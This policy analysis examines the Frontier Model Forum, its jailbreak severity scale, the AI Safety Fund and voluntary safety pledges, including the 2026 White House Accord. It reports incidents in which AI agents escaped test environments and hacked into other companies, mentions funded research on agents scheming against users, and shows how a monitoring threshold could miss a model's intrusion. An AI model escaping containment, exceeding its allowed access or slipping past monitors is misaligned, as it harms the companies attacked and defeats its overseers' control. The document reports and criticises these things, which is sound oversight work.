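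The Frontier Model Forum's channel is for sharing information. In slides titled "Information Sharing", prepared for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 14 May, the Forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The March 2025 agreement is therefore not a way of keeping the government informed, although several members have separate voluntary arrangements with US agencies.

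The distinctions are sound, but some of the recommendations the Forum bases on them suit its members. It wants legislators to avoid broad definitions of a reportable incident and to consult the companies that would have to report. It also wants to keep voluntary sharing from accidentally triggering a duty to report. There is a decent argument for both, since a flood of trivial reports can hide the serious ones, and companies will share less with one another if each warning might lead to a penalty.

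The drawback is that regulators may never hear about near misses. The Forum thinks these generally belong in voluntary channels, and if the law is vague about the difference between a near miss and an incident, the company decides which one occurred. Legislators could limit that discretion and still protect candid exchange by making the duty to report depend only on what happened, regardless of what the company had already told its rivals.

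### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported a use of the channel that the Forum had not listed among its examples. The story, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relied mainly on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more capable one, and the companies call it adversarial when it breaks their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

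The subject was already public. OpenAI and Google had published complaints about copying on the same day in February, and Anthropic and the Forum each published a document about it eleven days later. The timing suggests some coordination but doesn't prove it. Copying also fits reasonably well under "threats", since a developer that harvests a model's answers against its terms is using the model without permission.

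Meserole argued to Congress in June that copying models is a safety risk because a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. A foreign government could then use those abilities against the United States, and so could any criminal if the copy's developer released it openly. He also claimed that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against this kind of copying.

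The companies also have a clear commercial motive. Chinese developers release most of their models for anyone to download, and US companies fear losing customers to cheaper imitations. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. But the three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

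Each motive, on its own, would lead the companies to target different developers. A start-up that copied a model and carefully rebuilt its safeguards would take customers from the original developer without making the public much less safe. A developer that built an equally capable model on its own and released it without safeguards would create the danger that Meserole described. A scheme for detecting breaches of the terms of service would catch the start-up but not the other developer.

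Sharing information about copiers therefore serves both security and commerce, but commerce probably explains the focus on copiers better. The limits on how members may use shared information do not show which motive matters more either, because blocking a copier's account is a security measure whatever the motive. Self-interest may even help, because each company gains directly from a warning about copiers and so is less tempted to leave the work to its rivals. Even so, members were sharing less than they might have, partly because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

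### A common scale for jailbreaks

The jailbreak scale, released in November 2026 as version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats, is the closest thing the Forum has to a joint technical standard. Kumari, in *Explained*, points out that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anyone has broken into a company or stolen its data. The Forum argues that without a common scale, different teams may rate the same jailbreak differently and work on minor problems before serious ones.

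Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. An assessor gives a jailbreak zero to three points in each of four categories.

| Category | Zero points | Three points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | The model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
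| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure how severe a jailbreak is, and the other categories measure how likely someone is to use it. The combined score puts the jailbreak in a tier from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it limits how far the other scores can move the result. For example, attackers can already pay criminals to overwhelm a website with traffic. A jailbreak that only helps them do the same thing scores zero for capability gain, even if it is public and easy to use. The Forum stresses that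 such a jailbreak can still cause harm, but that ordinary security practices should deal with it.

The standard of comparison changes as technology improves, so the same jailbreak can score differently in 2026 and 2028. Anthropic had illustrated this in a similar draft scale with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today any scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak with the same effect would score nothing. A changing standard is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but a poor measure of total danger. If models without safeguards become more capable, ratings will fall even as more people gain access to dangerous abilities.

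Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July that Anthropic had published its draft as it restored access to its model Fable 5. The draft's four categories are almost the same as those in the Forum's later version. Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had shaped the Forum's version, but it seems likely, since an Anthropic executive credited security experts "across member companies" with putting the framework together.

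The resemblance matters because of Anthropic's dispute with the US government in June about jailbreak severity. Anthropic's defence was that less capable models could do the same things. On a scale that compares each jailbreak with existing models, that would mean a score of zero for capability gain. This comparison may well be the right principle, but outsiders should know that Anthropic had drafted much the same scale while the dispute was still recent.

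### Would two assessors agree?

The Frontier Model Forum says it still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether those ratings match real differences in risk. A scale could pass the first test and fail the second, because assessors might all agree on a rating that has little to do with the risk.

Disagreement seems most likely over capability gain, because assessors have to know what every widely available model and tool can already do, and few people have that knowledge. Interests also differ, since a researcher who reports a jailbreak may want a high rating, while the developer may prefer a low one. Anthropic's draft offers some protection by letting assessors use their own judgment to raise a rating above the calculated level, but not to lower it.

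A test would be fairly easy to run. Several assessors, some of them outside the member companies, could rate the same jailbreaks without seeing one another's scores. Researchers often measure the result with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors put 60 of 100 jailbreaks in the same tier, and guessing would have produced 30 matches, then κ = (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.43. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.43, a company could not safely assume that its "high" tier meant the same as a rival's.

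The Forum advises against relying on the framework until it is revised after comments close on 21 December 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. None of the executives who welcomed the release promised in their statements to use the scale or publish the results. The Forum also announced no deadline for fixing a jailbreak in the critical tier, so a member could rate a flaw as critical and leave it unfixed without breaking any rule the Forum has announced.

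### Does any document bind a member?

The only prohibition on members described in the Forum's public materials is in its account of the information-sharing agreement, which bars them from using a rival's information for other purposes. The Forum has not reported whether members comply, and it has not published a document showing which members follow its guidance. Its April 2025 technical report on capability assessments draws mainly on members' practices, but the Forum explained that the report was meant to give a view of the whole field, not of any single organisation's methods. It therefore describes good testing without showing whether a particular company does it.

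Testing methods change quickly, and a company's specialists may describe their failures more freely if what they say won't be turned into a rule. These are good reasons not to make the Forum's guidance binding too early, but they are weaker reasons not to report who follows it. The Forum could publish a yearly table of which members have adopted each recommendation and still leave adoption voluntary.

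Guidance can also become binding through other institutions. Meserole told Congress that the Forum contributes to work on formal standards, and he cited a project at INCITS, a US standards committee for information technology, as one current effort to standardise frontier AI frameworks. Such standards are normally voluntary too, but a government can write them into law and a customer can require them in a contract. If that happens, terms the Forum's members have left undefined, such as "significant", will need definitions that someone else can check.

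## Who pays, and what does the pooled money buy?

AI companies pay for their joint work in two ways. Their membership dues fund the Frontier Model Forum, much as industry money funds FINRA and INPO. They also contributed, along with philanthropists, to the AI Safety Fund (AISF), which pays outside researchers. Members can reasonably expect some say over how a trade body spends their dues. Research grants are different, because a study of a company's model is much less useful if the company could have influenced it.

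### What the dues pay for

Between July 2023 and June 2024 the Forum took in $2,000,000 in dues and $1,096 from other sources, according to the tax return on Siviq. It spent $1,026,420.

| Item | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay, payroll taxes and benefits | $401,888 | 39% |
| Legal fees | $202,278 | 20% |
| Advertising | $165,105 | 16% |
| Other outside services, except accounting | $77,864 | 8% |
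| Travel | $73,882 | 7% |
| Everything else | $105,403 | 10% |

The Forum spent almost as much on lawyers and advertising together as on staff. The legal fees are not surprising, since four competitors were setting up a corporation together. The advertising is harder to explain. It cost about twice as much as wages for employees other than Meserole, though the first of those employees started only in March 2024. A new organisation may need publicity to attract staff and members, but the Forum did not itemise its advertising spending.

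The Forum spent only $3,953 on conferences and meetings, surprisingly little for a body that works largely through meetings. The member companies presumably provided the rooms, and the Forum's accounts don't include their specialists' time, so the dues understate what the companies contribute.

The Forum ended the year with net assets of $974,676, including $500,000 it was still owed. It had about $403,000 in cash and savings, enough for less than five months at that year's rate of spending.

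The Forum has not published what each company pays, but the fee may be a flat $500,000, the same as the unpaid amount. If the four founders split the $2 million equally, each owed $500,000. The Forum put its revenue for the following year, when it had six members, at $3 million, which is also $500,000 per member. A flat fee would also match the companies' equal seats on the board. If the fee is flat, the three companies planning SAFA provide half of the Forum's income.

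The Forum's annual report gives spending for both years only in percentages. Programmes took 55 per cent in one year and 61 per cent in the other, and administration took most of the rest. Without a total for the second year, outsiders cannot work out how much of the $3 million the Forum spent. It is clearer that the dues did not buy outside research in the first year, when the Forum reported no grants because another organisation was managing the AISF.

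### Two rounds of grants

The AISF started in October 2023 with over $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (whose organisation, Schmidt Sciences, appears in later lists) and Jaan Tallinn. The donors have not published how much each gave. Two of the philanthropists also had ties to the companies. Schmidt used to run Google, and both he and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in Anthropic in 2021.

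The Frontier Model Forum also had a political reason to want the AISF. Its members had promised the White House that year to help outsiders find and report flaws in their models, and the Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2024 | December 2025 |
| How researchers came to apply | By invitation | Open calls, which drew over 100 proposals |
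| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | Over $5.2 million |
| Average grant (arithmetic) | About $333,000 | Over $470,000 |

The first round produced at least two sets of tests that developers can use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions with original photographs and microscope images. The questions test whether a model can help someone fix problems in virus experiments, which takes practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons but held them back while reviewers checked whether publishing them would be dangerous.

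It makes sense for developers to buy a test of this kind jointly, because every developer needs one and, once it exists, another developer can use it at little extra cost. Developers that paid nothing can use it too, so the free-rider problem also applies here.

The second round of grants was broader. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the projects only by title, so the grouping here is approximate.

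| Subject | Grantees and their projects |
|---|---|
| Biology | California Institute of Technology (detecting dangerous imitations of proteins); Faculty AI (automated attempts to make models give dangerous help); FutureHouse (benchmarks for experiments that AI designs) |
| Cyberattacks | Morgan State University (people working with and without AI tools); University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (agents that operate computers); Nemesys Insights (a benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people, apparently on industrial control systems) |
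| Agents and model behaviour | Apollo Research (spotting agents that scheme against their users); SecureBio (whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm); FAR.AI (the gap between models' safety and attackers' abilities); Institute for Decentralized AI (oversight of networks of agents); University of Toronto (how agents sanction one another) |

These are not soft subjects. A good monitor for scheming agents, for example, could embarrass any of the companies that paid for it.

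The Forum was slow to award the grants. Applications closed on 20 January 2025 for cybersecurity and 31 January for agents, but the Forum made the awards only in November. Projects could last up to a year, so a team that planned its work around the models of January 2025 might finish in late 2026, several model generations later.

Separately from the two rounds, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, paid for a laboratory trial. Researchers would compare how many novices completed a multi-step biological procedure with a leading AI model and how many did so with only the internet. This would measure a model's practical help to novices more directly than a written test, because a model can give correct answers that a novice still cannot put into practice. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when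 to release them. The Forum did not specify whether the money came from the AISF or from dues.

### How the fund chose its grantees

Meridian Institute, a US non-profit consultancy that ran the AI Safety Fund until 2025, invited researchers to apply for the first round of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* gives no reasons for choosing them over others. Inviting applicants is quick but favours researchers the organisers already know.

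The open calls were more explicit. Evaluators for the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity were to judge proposals on eight criteria, including feasibility, qualifications, plans for peer review and whether others could use the results. Applicants also had to follow a conflict-of-interest policy. The fund said that it was independent of its donors and that critical views of them "will not preclude research proposals from being awarded funds". It repeated this assurance in its call on AI agents.

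The assurance is worth having, but it covers only what applicants think of the donors. The donors could still have influenced which subjects the fund invited people to study. Experts from AI companies were to sit on the fund's advisory committee alongside independent experts, and Meridian Institute promised in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) to draw on the member companies' expertise. There was good reason to involve the companies, which know most about their models, but it meant the fund was never completely separate from its donors.

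The fund pays only for research on deployed models, which also suits the companies. Grantees cannot use the money to study a model while its developer is still deciding whether to release it, when evidence of problems would be most useful. Outsiders would need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model anyway, but a fund that the developers helped to create was well placed to ask for it.

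A grantee may also work directly for a company whose models it studies. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before their release, and both companies described the results in documents published with the models. That does not show that either company paid for the tests, and the Forum did not disclose in its announcement whether any grantee earns fees from its members. Such fees would not make the research bad, but they would give a researcher who hopes for another contract a reason to soften criticism. Barring everyone who has worked with a developer would exclude some of the best testers, so the Forum could instead disclose any fees beside each grant and let readers judge.

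### When the manager closed

On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was winding down because of a financial crisis, which it blamed on a shrinking pipeline of work and funding cuts for US non-profits. The Forum, which dates the announcement to June, then took over the AISF.

Until then, an outside organisation with its own board managed the fund, and a company that disliked a proposed grant would have had to put pressure on that organisation. The Forum now manages the fund, and the companies appoint the Forum's board. Amazon and Meta have seats on it although they are not among the fund's listed donors. The philanthropists who donated have no seats.

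According to an unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's notice about the transfer, the organisers consider the Forum's closeness to leading developers an advantage because it would help the fund match research to new safety priorities. This is a reasonable argument, since researchers can waste a year on a problem that developers have already solved. But that closeness also makes it easy for the fund to neglect problems that developers would rather nobody studied.

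There is no evidence that a company has blocked or altered a grant. Applications for the second round closed more than three months before Meridian's announcement, so Meridian may have done much of the assessment. The Frontier Model Forum described the selection as "a rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers or say who made the final choice. It once described the fund as "administered independently". It dropped that phrase from the later version of its *AI Safety Fund* page but still called the research independent.

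### Has anyone replenished the fund?

No new money appears to be coming into the Forum's fund. In 2023 the donors called their money "initial funding", which suggested that more would follow. By August 2026 the Forum mentioned no new donation and promised only to spend the "remaining funds" on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. In its annual report, it had put the fund at $12 million and claimed to have allocated more than $10 million, which would leave less than $2 million at the end of 2025.

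The pooled money is tiny compared with what the companies spend on growth. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Forum, planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year. At that rate, they would spend an amount equal to the entire AISF in about nine minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres are expensive and each company also funds its own safety research. But the companies could easily afford to replenish the fund, so cost can't be the reason they haven't.

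Philanthropic grants are closer in scale to the AISF. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant. That one organisation's grant is three times the size of the AISF. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving backs Redwood, and Stan added that the next wave of this money depends on AI companies' stock market listings, so philanthropic funding may depend on the companies' success even if they don't control it.

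### A fund that a government runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project. It pays for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In February 2026 the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that the fund had over £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other contributors included Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, philanthropists, investors, and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

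According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its contribution would let the fund support more of the projects it had vetted, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. The companies appoint the Forum's managers but not the institute's. A company that wanted to stop a grant would have to lobby civil servants, who work for ministers rather than the donors.

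The companies still have some connection to the work. The UK AI Security Institute has seven expert advisers who guide the research, and two of them have ties to AI companies. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, although the department listed only his post at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute also depends on developers for early access to their models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

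Government management has not made the fund permanent either. In February the department promised a second round for the summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute was telling applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Carmakers and cigarette makers

Other industries have paid for research into the harm their products might do. In the late 1970s US carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency distrusted each other's studies of exhaust fumes. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute and agreed to split its core costs equally. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

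Neither sponsor has a seat on the institute's board. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the results with the reviewers' commentary, whether or not they suit a sponsor. This arrangement proved useful after two large studies in the 1990s linked fine particles in the air to premature death. Industry groups attacked the findings and demanded the data. The institute commissioned an independent team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results.

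In January 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, US cigarette makers announced a research committee in newspaper advertisements across the country. They promised it a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". The scientific advisers to the committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, chose many of its grants, and plenty of the research was sound. But much of it dealt with the general biology of disease instead of what cigarettes did to smokers. The companies' lawyers also selected "special projects", which bypassed the advisers and often helped the industry in court. The companies agreed to close the council in their 1998 settlement with US states. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, found that the companies had used the council as part of a long scheme to deceive the public.

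Respected scientific advisers were not what separated the two bodies, since both had them. The Health Effects Institute had three safeguards that the tobacco council lacked:

- half of its money came from a regulator, which had no wish to see pollution excused;
- nobody who worked for a sponsor sat on the board or could approve a project outside the normal process; and
- it was committed in advance to publishing the results.

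The first safeguard probably supported the others, because each sponsor had a reason to object if the institute favoured its opponent. But two cases are too few to show how much each safeguard contributed, and the sponsors' motives also differed. Carmakers wanted findings that a regulator would accept, while cigarette makers wanted the public to keep believing the question was open.

| Fund | Who pays | Who runs it | Company people with a formal role |
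|---|---|---|---|
| AISF until 2025 | Four AI companies and philanthropists | Meridian Institute | Some places on the planned advisory committee |
| AISF since 2025 | The same donors | Frontier Model Forum | The companies' directors on the Forum's board |
| Alignment Project | Public bodies, companies, philanthropists and investors | UK AI Security Institute | Two of seven advisers |
| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and carmakers, half each | The institute itself | None on the board |
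| Council for Tobacco Research | Cigarette makers | The industry's own council | Executives, and lawyers who chose some projects |

The AISF differs from a tobacco council in that its donors openly acknowledge that their products could be dangerous, and it pays people to look for the dangers. Its structure has nevertheless moved towards the bottom row of the table. It receives no public money, its manager answers to the companies, and its promise to publish has exceptions for dangerous findings. Those exceptions are necessary in biology, but someone outside the industry should decide when they apply, as the Forum arranged for its laboratory trial.

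With so little money left, recruiting a government to pay half would hardly be worthwhile. The Forum could instead have an outside panel choose the remaining grants, and publish the panel members' names and any fees that grantees receive from AI companies. This would cost little and restore some of the independence that the fund lost when Meridian closed.

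## Do companies keep the safety pledges they make together?

Outsiders can confirm that AI companies did roughly half of what they promised the White House in 2023. There is less evidence about later pledges, partly because the newest are only weeks old and partly because the signatories promised few things that outsiders could check.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the month the Frontier Model Forum launched, seven companies agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight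 Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the pledges as steps companies could take while the government worked on regulation.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, and the whole group settled their disagreements. The researchers gave a company a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and they did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

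The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), and Apple came last with four (13.3 per cent).

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
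| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The highest score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed by default. The lowest score, for weight security, is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give it as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results. The difference is due to Palantir, which has full marks in their tables but is listed in their text among the companies with zero. Weight security is the weakest category with either figure, and the discrepancy changes the overall average by less than one point.

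These scores measure disclosure, so a company's actual conduct could be better or worse than its score suggests. The companies promised to publish information only in the commitment on public reporting, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero for security. Some secrecy about security is sensible, although at least one company had found something it could safely publish for each indicator on model weights. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

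The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 points, or 75.6 per cent. If each awarded points at about the same rate as the final scores, they would have agreed half the time by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.5. That is high enough to trust the broad pattern, but too low to give much weight to a gap of one or two points between companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. On rewards for reporting flaws, the members averaged 75 per cent and the others 10 per cent. Forum membership largely decided who got one of the 30 points, but that accounts for only about 3 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. A likelier explanation for the gap is that the members are the leading developers, with large staffs to test models and write the documents that the researchers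 counted.

Early signatories also scored higher, but they are nearly the same group as the Forum's members. The first seven companies to sign were Inflection, a start-up, and the six that now belong to the Forum. Inflection scored only 36.7 per cent, which does not support the idea that signing early made a company more diligent. It is an odd case, though, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024.

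The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because nobody took the same measurements before July 2023. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them attract customers. Sharing non-public information about risks with the government has no such benefit, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had done it.

The wording made the commitments easy to evade. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to apply it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version defined phrases such as "protecting children". Wang and colleagues recommend that companies sign specific promises suited to their business and report what they have done about each one after, say, six months. Anthropic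 already had a web page matching its commitments to its actions, which suggests that such reporting would not be much of a burden.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that they promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said they had also committed, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

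The first promise is easy to check because it required companies to publish a document by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A month after the summit, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies that had published policies. Ten were among the original 16 signatories. The missing signatories included Mistral and Zhipu. xAI was on the list but had published only a draft, which it promised to update within three months. It replaced the draft after six months.

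The second promise is harder to hold a company to, because each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That fits badly with what Donelan said in 2024, though Anthropic was candid about the pressure of competition. The weaker policy has not stopped Anthropic from being cautious, since it delayed a model in November 2026, but outsiders can no longer point to a broken promise if it decides against a delay.

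### What the Accord requires

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 carries the signatures of President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is one page long and describes four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes dangers from cyberattacks, biology and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model hacks into other systems by itself.
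2. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

Nothing in the four layers has the companies police each other, although Trump told reporters that they were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Google gets no right to inspect OpenAI, and each company chooses its own auditor. The companies' only joint commitment is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which raises an antitrust question because they are competitors.

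According to legal commentary republished on Mondaq, the Accord sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. It also does not name the auditors, set their qualifications or methods, or require anyone to publish their findings.

A subtler weakness is that the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company sets an alarm to sound when a model contacts outside computers more than 100 times a day. The auditor confirms that the alarm sounds at the 101st contact. A model that broke into a computer in 50 attempts would not set it off, and the audit would still be accurate. To prevent this, someone other than the company must specify what the controls have to catch, which the planned SAFA might do.

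Critics have also objected to the pact's wording. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates security agreements with companies, complained that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. The official found "will" only in the promise to hold meetings. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the pact's closing lines, which appear in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), include "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The companies did make a promise, but they left themselves plenty of room to decide what would fulfil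 it.

### Does the Accord add anything?

One argument that the pact adds little is that every signatory already had all four layers. *Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central newsletter article, makes this argument and adds that the companies agreed to less than they had publicly demanded that same month. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

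Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, puts more weight on the summer's incidents, when AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked into other companies. The developers had early-warning systems but discovered virtually all of these cases afterwards. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. Trump later overrode the order.

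The incidents are good evidence that the companies' own monitoring is inadequate, but weaker evidence against the Accord as a whole, because its second and third layers are meant to check whether that monitoring works. An auditor with real access might have found the gaps before the agents did.

Supporters mostly value the Accord for what it could become. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves questions unanswered. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators could then require the audits and set rules for the auditors without prescribing technical safeguards that would soon be out of date. The regular meetings could produce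 the detail such a law would need.

Codification also has critics. According to AI Central, the six companies would in effect have written the rules in advance, and smaller developers would bear the full cost of building what the signatories already have. The strength of this objection depends on who counts as a frontier developer. The Accord covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models, and a law with the same scope would spare most small firms. The objection would apply more to a law that also covered developers well behind the frontier.

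### The first deadlines

The original Accord had no deadlines, but officials and the signatories agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House account reported by CNA.

| By | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways |
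| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These plans are the main public evidence of compliance so far. They cast some doubt on the claim that every signatory already had all four layers, since companies that already had the team, the auditor and the standards would hardly need until the end of January to get them. A developer may, for instance, have paid outsiders to test particular models without ever letting them examine its internal controls. But the dates may be partly for show, and some companies may just be renaming existing teams.

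Outsiders will be able to check some of these pledges. A company can name its auditor and publish its process for controls without helping an attacker. Outsiders will learn less from the board committee, which could meet on time, read a damning report and keep it private. It is also unclear whether all six companies will have the same "minimum internal standards". If each sets its own, the least careful company can comply by setting a low one.

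### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more demanding promise about two weeks before the Accord. Dario Amodei called for permanent outside evaluators inside the companies that build frontier models, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Elon Musk endorsed the idea, writing "Dario is right", but that statement did not commit xAI to accepting evaluators.

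An ordinary auditor visits periodically and relies largely on the company's records. An embedded evaluator would be present during a model's training and could notice if the company had failed to record something or had ignored a warning. Such an evaluator might have helped in the summer, when the developers found out late.

Sanger wrote that the companies had promised this in the Accord, including the power to blow the whistle. He seems to have merged two separate promises, because the four layers mention only an external auditor or evaluator, who need not be on the premises. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI could therefore meet the Accord's terms without letting anyone in permanently.

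Sanger compares embedded evaluators to International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who visit nuclear sites. The agency employs those inspectors, so a plant that disliked their findings could not end their contracts. Whether AI evaluators would have similar protection depends on who employs them and whom they are allowed to share their findings with.

The September 2026 statements show that the two companies made the promise, but not that an evaluator has started work at either. To show that, a company would have to name its evaluators, publish the terms of their access, and let them describe in their own words what they can and cannot see. Until then, there is too little evidence to say that the companies have kept the promise or broken it.

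### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway backed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026. Ten companies also backed it, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, according to BetaKit. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign.

On paper, the Paris call goes further than the Accord. Besides independent testing and emergency shutdowns, the companies agreed to give early warnings, follow common technical standards, and disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. Anyone can check the disclosures by reading them. The public will learn of the early warnings only if the recipients talk about them, and the shutdown promise won't be tested until something goes badly wrong.

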